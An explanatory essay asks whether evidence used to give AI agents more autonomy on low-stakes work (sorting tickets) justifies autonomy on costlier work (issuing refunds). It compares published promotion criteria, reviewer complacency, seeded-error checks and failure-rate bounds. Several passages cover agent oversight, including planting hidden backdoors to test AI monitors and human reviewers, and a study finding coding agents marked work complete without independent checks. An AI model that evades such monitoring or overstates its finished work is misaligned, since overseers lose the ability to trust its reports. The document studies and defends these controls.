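# Do criteria for giving AI agents more autonomy carry over from low-stakes to high-stakes work?

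## Autonomy levels, promotion criteria and what it means for one to transfer

An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions through software tools, such as sending an email or making a payment. Organisations that run agents have to decide how much each one may do before a person checks its work, and many loosen supervision once the agent has a good record. They usually build that record on low-stakes work, where mistakes are easy to repair. It is less clear how far they can rely on the record, or on the rule they used to judge it, when the agent moves to work where a mistake costs money or reaches an outside customer.

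Suppose a retailer has used an agent to sort internal support tickets for three months. The agent sends each staff request, such as a broken laptop or a missing payslip, to the team that handles it, and nobody has found an error. The manager responsible for the agent now wants it to issue customer refunds without human approval. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval as a workflow that suits agents, but recommends that people oversee large refunds until they have more confidence in the agent's reliability. The manager has to work out how much evidence should justify that confidence.

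### Agents and their autonomy levels

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the field and found no agreed definition of an agent. It quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which is awkward here because it requires independence, and independence is what the manager wants to adjust. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent more plainly as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Under that definition, a ticket sorter is an agent whether or not someone checks every ticket.

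An autonomy level is how much an agent may do before a person must approve or review its work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. The last column of the table applies them to the refund case.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent when needed | A clerk handles the claim and asks the agent to look up the order |
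| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and execution, and can take over at any point | The agent drafts some decisions while the clerk works on others, and the clerk can edit any draft |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent does most of the work | The agent works through the queue and asks how to treat a regular customer who missed the deadline |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in for blockages and consequential actions | The agent pays refunds below a limit and the clerk approves the rest |
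| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and holds an emergency off switch | The agent pays or refuses every claim |

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which for refunds would often be the customer. The table instead puts a clerk in that role, because the approval that matters to the retailer comes from its own staff. The manager is asking for level 5, and level 4 with a sensible limit is an obvious alternative.

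Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy level is a choice its developers make, separate from what the agent is capable of. They describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools, computer and request, which is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the person decides to look for reports first, and the agent suggests search terms. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report with its own data analysis. This is a thought experiment with no measurements, but it is enough to show that a capable system can run under close supervision. A weak system can also run alone if the task is simple and well-bounded.

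*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two agent systems that ExxonMobil runs one autonomy level below what they could technically do. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this unsupervised, but a person approves its consequential repairs because a bad repair can corrupt downstream data systems. The second helps engineers interpret oil-field reports and may only advise, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. These are the company's own accounts of its decisions, so they show capability and permission being separated in practice but don't establish whether ExxonMobil chose the right levels.

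An autonomy level also applies to an agent on a particular task. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open AI model for mathematics and search, rates how autonomously AI worked in each part of the research behind the model. Experimentation and deployment reached level 4 on its five-level scale, while the design of the model's architecture was at level 2. The ratings are the contributors' own judgements, but the pattern is plausible, and it means that the description "a level 4 agent" is incomplete unless it names the task. The retailer could run the same system at level 5 on tickets and level 1 on refunds.

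Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its agency, which is roughly what its tools allow it to do. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. The ticket sorter has never had a tool that pays out money, so the manager wants to add a powerful tool and remove supervision at the same time. Feng and colleagues also propose that outside bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that a certificate lapse when the agent's tools or environment change. By that standard, the retailer would have to reassess its agent as soon as it connected the payment system, regardless of how the agent had performed on tickets.

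### What counts as a promotion criterion

A promotion criterion is the evidence an agent must show before its owner moves it to a higher autonomy level. A simple version, from the software company GitLab, is to write down the required acceptance or success rate, and the number of instances it must cover, before giving an agent more freedom on a step. Some proposals also include demotion, the return to a lower level. *Soei* (2026), a scheme for coding agents, makes demotion automatic when test or production results cross a threshold. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) requires evidence on each skill and a person's recorded authorisation.

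"Three months without an error" is a weaker criterion than it sounds when compared with GitLab's advice. It specifies a length of time but not a number of cases. Nobody at the retailer set it in advance, so the manager may have noticed the clean record first and made it a criterion afterwards. It also depends on someone having checked the agent's work. GitLab warns that reviewers who approve many outputs drift into approving everything, after which a high acceptance rate mostly reflects the reviewers' habits rather than the agent's performance.

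### Four parts of the stakes

When deciding how much autonomy to give an agent, it helps to consider four aspects of the stakes separately instead of placing them on a single scale: how much harm a failure does, who bears the harm, whether anyone can undo it, and how long the failure takes to notice. OpenAI advises builders to rate each of an agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, using factors such as whether the tool can change records, whether its actions are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. These factors cover the size and reversibility of the harm fairly well, but they leave out who bears it and how long the failure takes to notice, which both matter a good deal for refunds.

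A larger payment can be easier to reverse than a smaller one. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a summary of US law, explains that a wire transfer generally binds the business that sends it, even if nobody there authorised it, as long as the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith. A consumer who buys goods by credit card can dispute the purchase if the goods do not arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant takes the loss. Suppose one agent wires $60 to the wrong supplier, and another spends $4,000 of its owner's money by card on furniture that never arrives. The $60 is probably harder to recover, but a rule that requires approval only above $500 would hold the furniture purchase for review and let the wire through.

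Who pays for an AI agent's error can change even when everything else stays the same. American Express has announced that it will protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an AI agent's error, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that it is the only card provider to do so, and that other banks tend to treat the purchase as one the customer authorised, which leaves the shopper to pay. In the retailer's case, a wrongly paid refund costs the retailer, and the manager can accept that risk on the company's behalf. A wrongly refused refund costs the customer, who has not agreed to that risk.

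Delay is easy to overlook because the agent's work looks fine in the meantime. ITWeb's *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* describes a hypothetical refund agent that closes a case in seconds to everyone's satisfaction, until the finance department discovers that the purchase was outside the refund window and the customer never sent the item back. The article adds that many small refunds can add up to a substantial loss. A longer delay makes that loss larger, because the agent can keep paying out wrongly until someone stops it. Customers will probably complain within days if the agent wrongly refuses a claim, but they have no reason to report money they were not owed.

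A misrouted ticket is about as mild as a failure can be on all four counts. It wastes a few minutes, the loss stays inside the company, forwarding the ticket fixes it, and the wrong team notices as soon as it opens the ticket. A typical refund might be only $50, so the difference in size is modest. Most of the added risk of refunds comes from the other three counts.

### Three meanings of transfer

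The manager's claim that the criterion worked on tickets and should work on refunds could mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence.

*Rate transfer* means that the agent's failure rate on low-stakes work also holds on high-stakes work. If it did, the manager could forecast losses before the agent paid any claims. Suppose the agent's true error rate on tickets is one in 2,000, low enough for a quiet three months, and the retailer handles 10,000 refund claims a month at $50 each. The manager would then forecast five wrong refunds a month, or $250. But refunds are a different task, because the agent has to read a policy with dates and exceptions and check whether an item came back. The people making requests also have different incentives, since an employee gains little by misdescribing a broken laptop, while a customer wants the money and may now have an AI agent helping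 to get it. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* describes shoppers who hand their returns to such agents. If the retailer's agent has a real error rate of one in 50 on refunds, the retailer loses $10,000 a month. The ticket record doesn't rule this out, so the manager has no good reason to assume rate transfer here.

*Ranking transfer* is the weaker claim that agents which do better on low-stakes work also do better on high-stakes work, even if their error rates change. Say the retailer has a second agent that misroutes one ticket in 200 and gets one refund in 20 wrong. The first agent is better at both jobs, so the ranking has transferred, although the first agent's error rate rose fortyfold and the second's tenfold. This would help the manager choose which agent to try on refunds, but it would not show that the better one is good enough, and at $10,000 a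 month it probably isn't. Rankings can also reverse. Handing doubtful cases to a person makes an agent look slow and unhelpful on tickets, but it could make that agent the safer choice for refunds.

*Rule transfer* means that the same promotion procedure still leads to good decisions on the high-stakes task when managers use fresh evidence and thresholds for that task. On tickets, a person might check the agent's decisions over a fixed number of cases, and the manager removes the check if the error rate stays below a limit based on how serious an error is. On refunds, the agent proposes and a clerk checks each proposal before any money moves. The limit is stricter, say one error in 500. An agent that gets one refund in 50 wrong should fail that test, given enough cases, and stay under supervision, which is the right result. So for this retailer, rule transfer can hold even when rate transfer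 does not. The retailer can reuse the procedure, but the three months of ticket data do not replace the test on refunds.

Rule transfer can also fail. The ticket procedure worked partly because a team that received a ticket by mistake sent it back, which revealed the error. If the retailer keeps counting only reported errors, it will miss most undeserved refunds and promote an agent that it should hold back. The retailer can fix this by having someone check a sample of refunds against the order and return records. How many such fixes turn a rule into a new one is a matter of judgement, but anyone who claims that a rule transfers should at least state which parts stayed the same.

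### Why organisations start with cheap work

Low-stakes work is a good place for an organisation to find out what an agent does wrong, because cases are plentiful, results come back quickly and mistakes do little damage. OpenAI gives the usual advice to start small, validate with real users and add capabilities over time.

Usage data suggest that most experience with agents comes from actions that can be undone. Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions that agents took through its public interface and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The figure is rough because Anthropic's AI model, Claude, classified the actions, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand. New users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users were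 still watching, since they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. But people built this trust mostly on software work, where they can usually undo a change.

It would be wasteful for the retailer to ignore the tickets entirely when deciding whether an agent can handle refunds. An agent that often misread short requests from staff would be a poor candidate for reading customers' complaints, and the retailer can learn that without risking a refund. Three months of tickets can also show whether the agent stops when a system is down and whether its logs are complete, both of which will matter when it handles money. Without this evidence, the retailer would have to put every candidate agent, including the hopeless ones, through a full trial on refunds, with clerks checking each claim. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), on agents that analyse satellite images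 for disaster response, comes fairly close to giving such experience no weight once the stakes rise. It finds that current evidence supports only the two lowest autonomy levels, and it reserves full autonomy for low-consequence sub-tasks such as screening out clouds.

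## Reading a promotion criterion and checking what it was tested on

Several groups have published promotion criteria, so the retailer's manager does not need to invent one. Before copying one, the manager should check what it measures, whether the severity of an error affects the result, and whether anyone has used it to promote an agent and then tracked how the agent performed.

### A criterion that counts corrections

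*The Digital Apprentice*, by Travis Weber and Rohit Taneja of the company Pheo, contains the most exact rule. An agent first only observes people at work, then moves through three tiers, separately for each skill. In the sandbox tier, it writes isolated drafts and a person reviews all of them. In the draft tier, a person approves each output before it has any outside effect. In the autonomous tier, the agent acts alone under automatic monitoring, and a person handles exceptions.

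Promotion from one tier to the next depends mainly on the correction rate, the share of the agent's outputs that a human reviewer changed or rejected. Weber and Taneja divide the agent's work on a skill into windows of consecutive outputs that do not overlap. For each window W they calculate:

ρ(W) = (1/|W|) × Σ c(x)

Here |W| is the number of outputs in the window, and c(x) is 1 if output x needed a human correction and 0 if it did not. The agent has to meet these conditions:

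- Its correction rate in the current window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- Its current correction rate is no higher than a fixed limit.
- If the organisation has a validated tool for scoring quality, a set share of the outputs in the window reaches a minimum score.

A person must also approve the promotion, but the system demotes the agent automatically if the correction rate passes a separate limit or if the agent's inputs look too unfamiliar.

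The rule leaves the window size and the limit to the user, so suppose each window holds 50 outputs and the limit is 5%. An agent receives 9, 7, 5 and 2 corrections in four successive windows, so its correction rate falls from 18% to 14%, 10% and 4%. The last rate is below both the limit and the rate three windows earlier, so the agent meets the rule's requirement on corrections. If each error costs $5, an agent that keeps making two errors in 50 without review will lose $10 every 50 outputs. If each error costs $50,000, it will lose $100,000. The result under the rule is the same in both cases, because c(x) is 1 whatever the error costs.

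An organisation could set a stricter limit for a skill where errors cost more, which would help up to a point. In a window of 50, the lowest correction rate above zero is 2%, so the manager could not use that window to check a limit of one error in 500 on refunds. Errors within one skill also differ in cost. A clerk's correction adds 1 to the sum whether it softens the wording of an email or cancels a wrong $4,000 refund. The manager could replace c(x) with the amount each error would have cost, but a few large errors would then dominate the average, and it would take many more cases to become stable.

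An agent that needs no corrections in any window fails the requirement to improve, because its number of corrections cannot fall any lower. The requirement makes some sense for Weber and Taneja's agent, which learns from its corrections, but a retailer that applied it to a finished product would deny promotion to its best candidate.

The pilot in *The Digital Apprentice* did not test the promotion rule. Weber and Taneja gave 40 to 60 prompts to an AI model, Qwen, in each arm, and another model, Gemma, scored the answers on six qualities, such as whether they offered a realistic next step. The average score was 0.717 when Qwen could only retrieve documents, and 0.957 after an onboarding process had turned an expert's material into guidance. The average fell to 0.930 when the prompts moved to a new topic, and returned to 0.957 after a change in how the system produced its answers. Gemma gave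 these scores before any person had checked the answers. Weber and Taneja report no correction rates, no error costs, and no agent moving from one tier to another. They fairly present the pilot as an illustration of the mechanisms, but it leaves open whether an agent that passes the rule deserves its promotion.

### Why a low correction rate may mean an inattentive reviewer

The correction rates in the example's four windows could also fall because the reviewer is catching fewer errors. Suppose the agent made nine errors in every window, and the reviewer caught nine, then seven, then five, then two. The correction rates would be the same as in the example, and the rule would promote an agent that still gets 18% of its outputs wrong. Requiring improvement makes this worse, because the correction rate also falls when a reviewer loses interest.

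People check a system less carefully once it seems reliable, which researchers who study how people work with machines call automation complacency. Weber and Taneja acknowledge the problem, and GitLab warns about reviewers who drift into approving everything. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) offers some direct evidence on AI agents. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed the automatic checks, or code with a defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence they had.

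Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and those interviews bear more directly on whether a criterion carries over from low-stakes to high-stakes work. One person checked the system's output at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another would not use AI output directly on a high-value task, but accepted it more readily when little was at stake. If the retailer's staff behave the same way, the agent's correction rate on tickets is low partly because they check tickets less carefully. The rate could then rise on refunds without any change in the agent, because the clerks would be checking more carefully. The evidence is weak, since the interviews cover only twelve people describing their own habits, and the experiment with 36 people varied the kind of defect, not the stakes. Still, it would be risky to compare correction rates across the two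 kinds of work as if the reviewers were equally careful in both.

Reviewers can also get worse without becoming careless. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests tire people until they approve by reflex, possibly long before a failure reveals the problem. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, a proposed framework for teams of people and AI, adds that polished AI output tends to receive less scrutiny when it needs more. Bara also argues that experienced staff catch AI errors well at first but lose the ability over months of reduced practice. The framework has not been field-tested, and this argument relies on earlier research in aviation and healthcare. If the argument holds for refunds, promoting the agent would slowly erode the skills of the clerks the retailer relies on to notice that the agent has deteriorated. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for agents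 in energy systems, addresses this problem at its two highest autonomy levels by having operators periodically withdraw the agent and measure whether the staff on duty can take over in time.

### Testing the reviewer with seeded errors

The usual way to counter reviewer complacency is to test the reviewer. In a seeded check, someone slips known errors into the reviewer's queue and counts how many the reviewer catches. *The Digital Apprentice* recommends periodic seeded checks. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, also treats human review as a control whose effectiveness needs evidence.

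Planted flaws have to cover more than the work that humans review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all of their agents' activity and measure the share that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. According to the paper, less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. A check that planted flaws only in the reviewers' queue would therefore provide little evidence about flaws that never reach it.

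A seeded check would give the retailer a better estimate of the agent's error rate than the correction rate alone. Suppose the manager plants 20 bad refund proposals and the clerk catches 12, or 60%. The clerk also corrected 2 of 50 real proposals, or 4%. If the clerk catches real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the agent's error rate is closer to 4% divided by 0.6, or 6.7%, and the agent no longer meets a 5% limit. Twenty planted errors give only a rough figure. The clerk's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which puts the agent's error rate between about 4.9% and 11%, before accounting for chance in the 50 real cases. Even so, that range is reason enough for the manager not to promote the agent yet.

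The planted errors must be about as hard to spot as real ones. Almost any clerk would catch a refund claim for an order that does not exist, so a claim made two days past the deadline is a fairer test. Someone also has to stop the payment if the clerk approves a planted claim.

Weber and Taneja say they treat the reviewer's engagement as something to monitor, but their promotion equation has no term for it. A manager who adopts the equation should add one, for example by refusing promotion unless the reviewer caught at least 90% of the planted errors in the same period. The quality score is a partial second check, as long as someone has confirmed that it picks up the errors that matter. In the pilot, nobody compared Gemma's scores with human ratings.

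### The AWS trust score

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, combines five measures of an agent's latest 50 actions into one trust score between 0 and 100. The last two columns of the table show the calculation for an agent that gets 90 on accuracy and 100 on the other four measures.

| Measure | What it covers | Weight | Example score | Points |
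|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Completing tasks correctly | 25% | 90 | 22.5 |
| Safety | Respecting boundaries and using only permitted tools | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Consistency | Using tools in a predictable pattern | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Compliance | Reasoning before acting and keeping to guardrails | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Efficiency | Avoiding needless retries and waste | 15% | 100 | 15 |
| Total | | 100% | | 97.5 |

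The score places the agent in one of four tiers. Up to 40, the agent can only read and list information. From 41 to 70, it can also write, but a person approves high-risk actions. From 71 to 90, it can execute and modify, and people review only the anomalies the system flags. From 91, it has full access, and people audit its work afterwards. To enter a tier, the agent must hold a score five points above the bottom of the tier's range for a whole window, so full access requires a score of 96.

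AWS does not explain how it turns accuracy into a score. If the score is the percentage of correct actions, the agent in the table got 5 of its last 50 actions wrong and still qualifies for full access. If its other scores were perfect, any accuracy above 84% would be enough. The agent would then keep full access until its total fell to 91, so its accuracy could drop to about 64%.

AWS guards against this kind of averaging by setting a minimum for safety, separate from the total, and immediately moving down any agent that falls below it. But the safety measure covers whether an agent stays within its boundaries and uses permitted tools. If an agent reasons in the usual way and, without retrying, refunds the wrong customer through a payment tool it is allowed to use, it has made only an accuracy error, which the safety minimum would not catch.

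Human operators provide another safeguard, because the agent's safety score is capped by how often they reject its proposed actions. If they reject 30%, the score can be no higher than 70. In the example, operators who rejected all five wrong actions would cap safety at 90 and lower the total to 95.5, just short of full access. If they missed one, the total would be 95.9, and if they missed two, it would be 96.3. So the promotion can depend on whether operators miss one or two wrong actions, at a stage when people review only anomalies and probably see few of the agent's ordinary mistakes.

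None of the five measures accounts for how much harm an error does. The design handles risk mainly through permissions. It screens for dangerous tools and requires a human to approve high-risk actions in the second tier, but has dropped this requirement by the time the agent has full access. It also tests the agent by mixing synthetic cases with known right answers into live traffic, and the retailer could test its clerks the same way. Fifty actions are too few to rule out a serious error that happens once in several hundred.

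AWS offers the weights and tiers as a starting template for one agent and reports no results from tests or deployments. The weights are a design choice, and there is no evidence yet that an agent scoring 97.5 does better under full access than one scoring 90.

### Handling cost outside the score

A promotion criterion can leave out the damage a failure could do if another part of the system limits that damage. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes such a design for agents that repair faults in a large cloud network. Its criterion uses five measures: how often the agent resolves incidents correctly without help, how long it takes, how often it acts unnecessarily or incorrectly, how often the system has to reverse its changes, and how often people override it. The agent must meet a threshold on every measure for a minimum period, though Malik gives no values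 for the thresholds or the period. Before each repair, a separate safety layer estimates which services and customers a failure would affect. If the impact would be too large, it blocks the repair and calls a person.

This is the only one of these schemes with results from live operation. Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood faults on their own, take unnecessary action in under 5% of cases, and have caused no impact visible to customers. These are the operator's own figures, without incident counts. They describe the whole system, including the safety layer, and do not compare agents before and after promotion. The safety layer could therefore be making up for a poor promotion criterion.

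The results also depend on the work being reversible. The design requires every action to be reversible, so the system can undo an unnecessary repair. A retailer that wrongly paid 5% of its refunds would have trouble getting the money back. It could copy the safety layer by limiting the size of each refund, but it would also need to limit the total.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) leaves more of the decision to the organisation. CHAP is a common format for recording how people and agents share work. An agent starts in shadow mode, where the system records its output without delivering it. In trial mode, people review every result. In production mode, the organisation's policy determines what they review. Shahid and colleagues list the evidence to collect before each move, including agreement with human decisions, rates of overrides and incidents,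 and whether performance holds up across shifts, teams and data conditions. The list also includes cost, but this seems to mean the cost of running the agent, since the protocol records the dollars spent on each output.

CHAP leaves the thresholds to each domain. The sample promotion rule requires a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents, no policy violations, limited rates of override and rejection, and sign-off by a person. The agent must also abstain about as often as expected, so a refund agent that never passes a doubtful claim to a clerk would not qualify. The rule accounts for severity by banning critical incidents, but someone has to define "critical". For the retailer, it might mean any wrong refund above $1,000.

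Shahid and colleagues also distinguish between a reviewer who rewords the agent's decision and one who replaces it with a different decision. That solves part of the problem with c(x), which counts both as 1. They warn that override records may be wrong, because reviewers can be rushed or biased, and that the protocol cannot protect against a reviewer who approves decisions without reading them.

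CHAP comes closest of these schemes to what rule transfer requires, because its procedure stays the same while the thresholds change with the task. But it does not help the manager choose those thresholds. It is still a draft, and its tests check whether software follows the specification, not whether agents that met the criterion went on to perform well.

### Using tests in place of reviewers' corrections

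Instead of relying on a clerk's attention, the retailer could ask for independent proof that each piece of work is right. *Soei* takes this approach to coding agents. Mohammed Nayeem Khan and Sarun Kumar K S of Intel examined 45 sessions of one developer's work with an agent. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without any independent check after the last edit (95% confidence interval: 17.1% to 35.7%). Of 322 tasks that the agent marked complete after editing, 186 had no such check.

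Khan and Kumar's proposed criterion requires more proof at each autonomy level. An agent may hand back work without having each step approved only if every claim of completion has proof or carries a flag. To run several sessions that build on each other's work, at least 95% of its completion claims must have proof, compared with 42.2% in the sessions they studied. Nobody has yet promoted an agent under these requirements. The prototype also detects only that a check ran, not whether the work passed, so it counts a failed test as proof. Fixing this is first on Khan and Kumar's list of improvements.

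This approach works fairly well for refunds. The warehouse's return records can show whether an item came back, and the order records can show whether the customer met the deadline. Fatigue doesn't affect these records, although both can contain errors.

In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) propose testing an agent on generated scenarios before it starts work. The scenarios come from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, rules and regulations. Agents at higher autonomy levels face more scenarios and a higher pass mark. Tuan and Sanyal state this as an axiom, a design requirement they have not derived from evidence. The requirements depend on the agent's autonomy level rather than the stakes of its work, so a ticket agent and a refund agent at the same level would face the same pass mark unless someone adjusted it. Tuan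 and Sanyal do suggest considering the consequences of failure when choosing how rigorous a verification method to use.

An agent must pass 95% of the scenarios for approval. If it passes at least 80% but less than 95%, a person decides. Tuan and Sanyal call these figures illustrative and have not calibrated them against real incidents. No agent in their pilot reached 95%. The pilot mainly compared ways of generating scenarios. Among its 1,800 scenarios, a set built from the ontology covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for a set built around invented user types. When two other AI models generated the scenarios, the ontology-based sets covered 40.3% and 30.1%. The certificate is supposed to require 95% coverage, but an agent could pass every scenario in any of these sets and still be untested on more than half of the requirements.

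The paper also contains a good example of why counting errors is not enough. A Vietnamese bank ran an agent that screens new customers, without letting its decisions take effect. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A correction rate would count these as two errors, but they probably matter more to the bank than all 27 correct cases, because the law holds it liable for a missed match. More cases without accented names would have added to the agent's record without revealing the fault.

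*A-CPES* addresses this last problem by requiring that evidence for promotion come from rare operating conditions instead of accumulated running hours. For the retailer, those conditions would be partial returns, claims near the deadline and altered receipts. Three months of ordinary claims might contain few of these cases, where a clerk's judgement matters most.

### How the criteria compare

Zheng and colleagues, who described the ExxonMobil agents, instead start by setting a ceiling on autonomy. They base it on how much accountability the organisation will accept, considering the scope of the impact and whether anyone can reverse it. A good record cannot raise an agent above that ceiling. The ceiling accounts for the stakes directly, but it does not specify how much evidence an agent needs to move up beneath it. The criteria in the table are meant to specify that, so the manager would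 need both.

| Criterion | What it counts | Whether the cost of an error enters | What its authors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Digital Apprentice* | Human corrections, plus a quality score where one exists | No, every correction counts as 1 | Answer quality on 40 to 60 prompts per arm, scored by a model; no promotions |
| AWS trust score | Weighted average of five measures over 50 actions, with a separate safety minimum | Not in the score; permissions and approvals limit some risky actions | No reported results |
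| Malik, network operations | Success, speed, wrong actions, reversals and overrides | Not in the promotion measures; a separate layer blocks actions with a large impact | Live operation of the whole system, by the operator's own account; no comparison before and after promotion |
| Shahid and colleagues, CHAP | Overrides, rejections, abstentions, incidents and policy violations | Partly, through a ban on critical incidents that each organisation defines | Whether software follows the specification |
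| *Soei* | Completion claims with independent proof | No | 45 sessions of one developer, to measure missing proof; no promotions |
| Tuan and Sanyal | Share of generated scenarios that the agent passes | Not in the pass mark, which rises with autonomy | Coverage and fault detection of generated scenarios; no promotions |

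## Calculating how much clean running a costlier task requires

To calculate how long an agent's clean record should be before it takes on expensive work, the manager needs the number of runs without a failure, the cost of a failure, and the average loss per run that the retailer will accept.

### The zero-failure bound

A run is one complete task, such as one ticket sorted or one refund decided. Suppose an agent fails on a share p of its runs, and the outcome of one run has no bearing on the next. The chance of one clean run is 1 − p, so the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The zero-failure bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

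(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. The bound is 5.8% after 50 clean runs, 0.6% after 500 and 0.1% after 3,000.

Here, "95% confidence" means that an agent with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the clean record. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance depends on what the manager believed before the trial. The agent may be much better than the bound, but a perfect score over 50 actions, the length of the AWS window, is still compatible with an error rate of one action in 17. One error during the trial raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.9% for 500 runs.

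### From a failure rate to an expected loss

Multiplying the bound by the cost of a failure gives the highest expected loss per run that the record still allows.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate | Expected loss if a failure costs $5 | If it costs $50 | If it costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 29 cents | $2.91 | $291 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 3 cents | 30 cents | $30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 cents | 5 cents | $5 |
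| 500,000 | 0.0006% | 0.003 cents | 0.03 cents | 3 cents |

After 500 clean runs, the manager can expect to lose at most 3 cents a run on a task where a failure costs $5, but up to $30 a run where a failure costs $5,000. Reducing that $30 to 3 cents would take about 500,000 clean runs, or more than four years at the retailer's 10,000 claims a month. In general, the number of clean runs needed is about three times the cost of a failure divided by the acceptable loss per run. For the same acceptable loss, a task where failure costs 1,000 times as much therefore needs 1,000 times as many clean runs.

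The retailer may not need to be that strict. Suppose a clerk's check costs $4 per claim. On cost alone, the manager could drop the check once the expected loss is below $4, which takes about 3,750 clean runs for a $5,000 refund and fewer than 40 for a $50 one. The check is worth even less if the clerk misses some errors. The evidence required therefore depends on what the retailer would otherwise spend on supervision, though this comparison leaves out harm to customers.

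If the clean runs come from tickets, all of these figures assume that the agent fails no more often on refunds than on tickets, which is the favourable case. If it fails ten times as often on refunds, the $30 becomes $300, and more clean tickets would not reveal the difference. The calculation also makes several other assumptions, most of which make the agent look better than it is.

### Failures that come in clusters

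The bound counts every run as a separate piece of evidence, but an agent's failures often share a cause, as the two missed sanctions matches at the Vietnamese bank did. Suppose the retailer's 500 tickets fall into 25 kinds, with 20 tickets of each, and the agent gets either all or none of the tickets of each kind right. The manager then has only 25 separate pieces of evidence, and the bound is 11%. Most real records of 500 tickets probably contain between 25 and 500 separate pieces of evidence.

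Failures can also bunch together in time, for example while an order database is out of date. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes this with two unknowns: the chance that a run fails, and the chance that it fails when the previous run did. Take an agent that fails on 1% of runs in the long term. If its failures are independent, it has a 0.7% chance of completing 500 clean runs. If each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another, failures come in bunches of about ten, and that chance rises to about 60%. You cannot tell this agent from one that rarely fails by looking at a clean record, because there are no failures to examine. Spreading the trial over several weeks and many kinds of claim would help more than adding cases from the same afternoon.

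### CFAgentBench and repeated success

*CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) offers some evidence of clustering in financial work. The benchmark describes 1,014 construction finance tasks, such as coding invoices and validating payroll, and Srivastava has built automatic grading for 40 of them so far. The agent works in simulated accounting, email and banking software. To pass, it must make the expected changes to the records, make none of the forbidden ones, and report any required answer. When a task involves moving money, the agent must prepare the payment and stop for a person's approval, and it fails if it executes the payment, even a correct one.

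Srivastava ran three open-weight models five times on each of the 40 tasks. The last column shows how often each model would have passed all five attempts if every attempt on every task had the same independent chance of success.

| Model | Passed a single attempt | Passed all five attempts | Expected for all five if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54% | 40% | 5% |
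| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 30% | 2% |

DeepSeek had the best score on single attempts but failed to repeat 43% of its successes. Srivastava had switched off random sampling and attributes the variation to the shared servers that ran the models. A company using the same servers would see this variation too, so one successful demonstration is weak evidence that a process will work reliably when it runs every week.

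All three models still passed all five attempts at a task much more often than independence would predict, because their successes were concentrated in particular tasks. Each model passed all 30 of its payroll runs, but none passed all five attempts at any task that required synchronising invoices between systems. If the 30 payroll runs were independent, they would put an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate. But they cover only six tasks, and counting each task as one piece of evidence raises the bound to 39%. Srivastava also treats the task as the unit of evidence, which leaves an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way on the overall scores, too much to rank the models.

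The models ranked differently on different kinds of work. On billing, the two Qwen models passed about 90% of single attempts and DeepSeek passed 37%. On project accounting, DeepSeek passed 78%, Qwen2.5 38% and Qwen3 only 7%. A company that chose its agent by its billing results would have chosen badly for project accounting, although these figures come from only six billing tasks and eight project accounting tasks. The time a person needs for a task was also not a good guide to how difficult the models found it. No model passed all five attempts on any task that takes a person less than five minutes.

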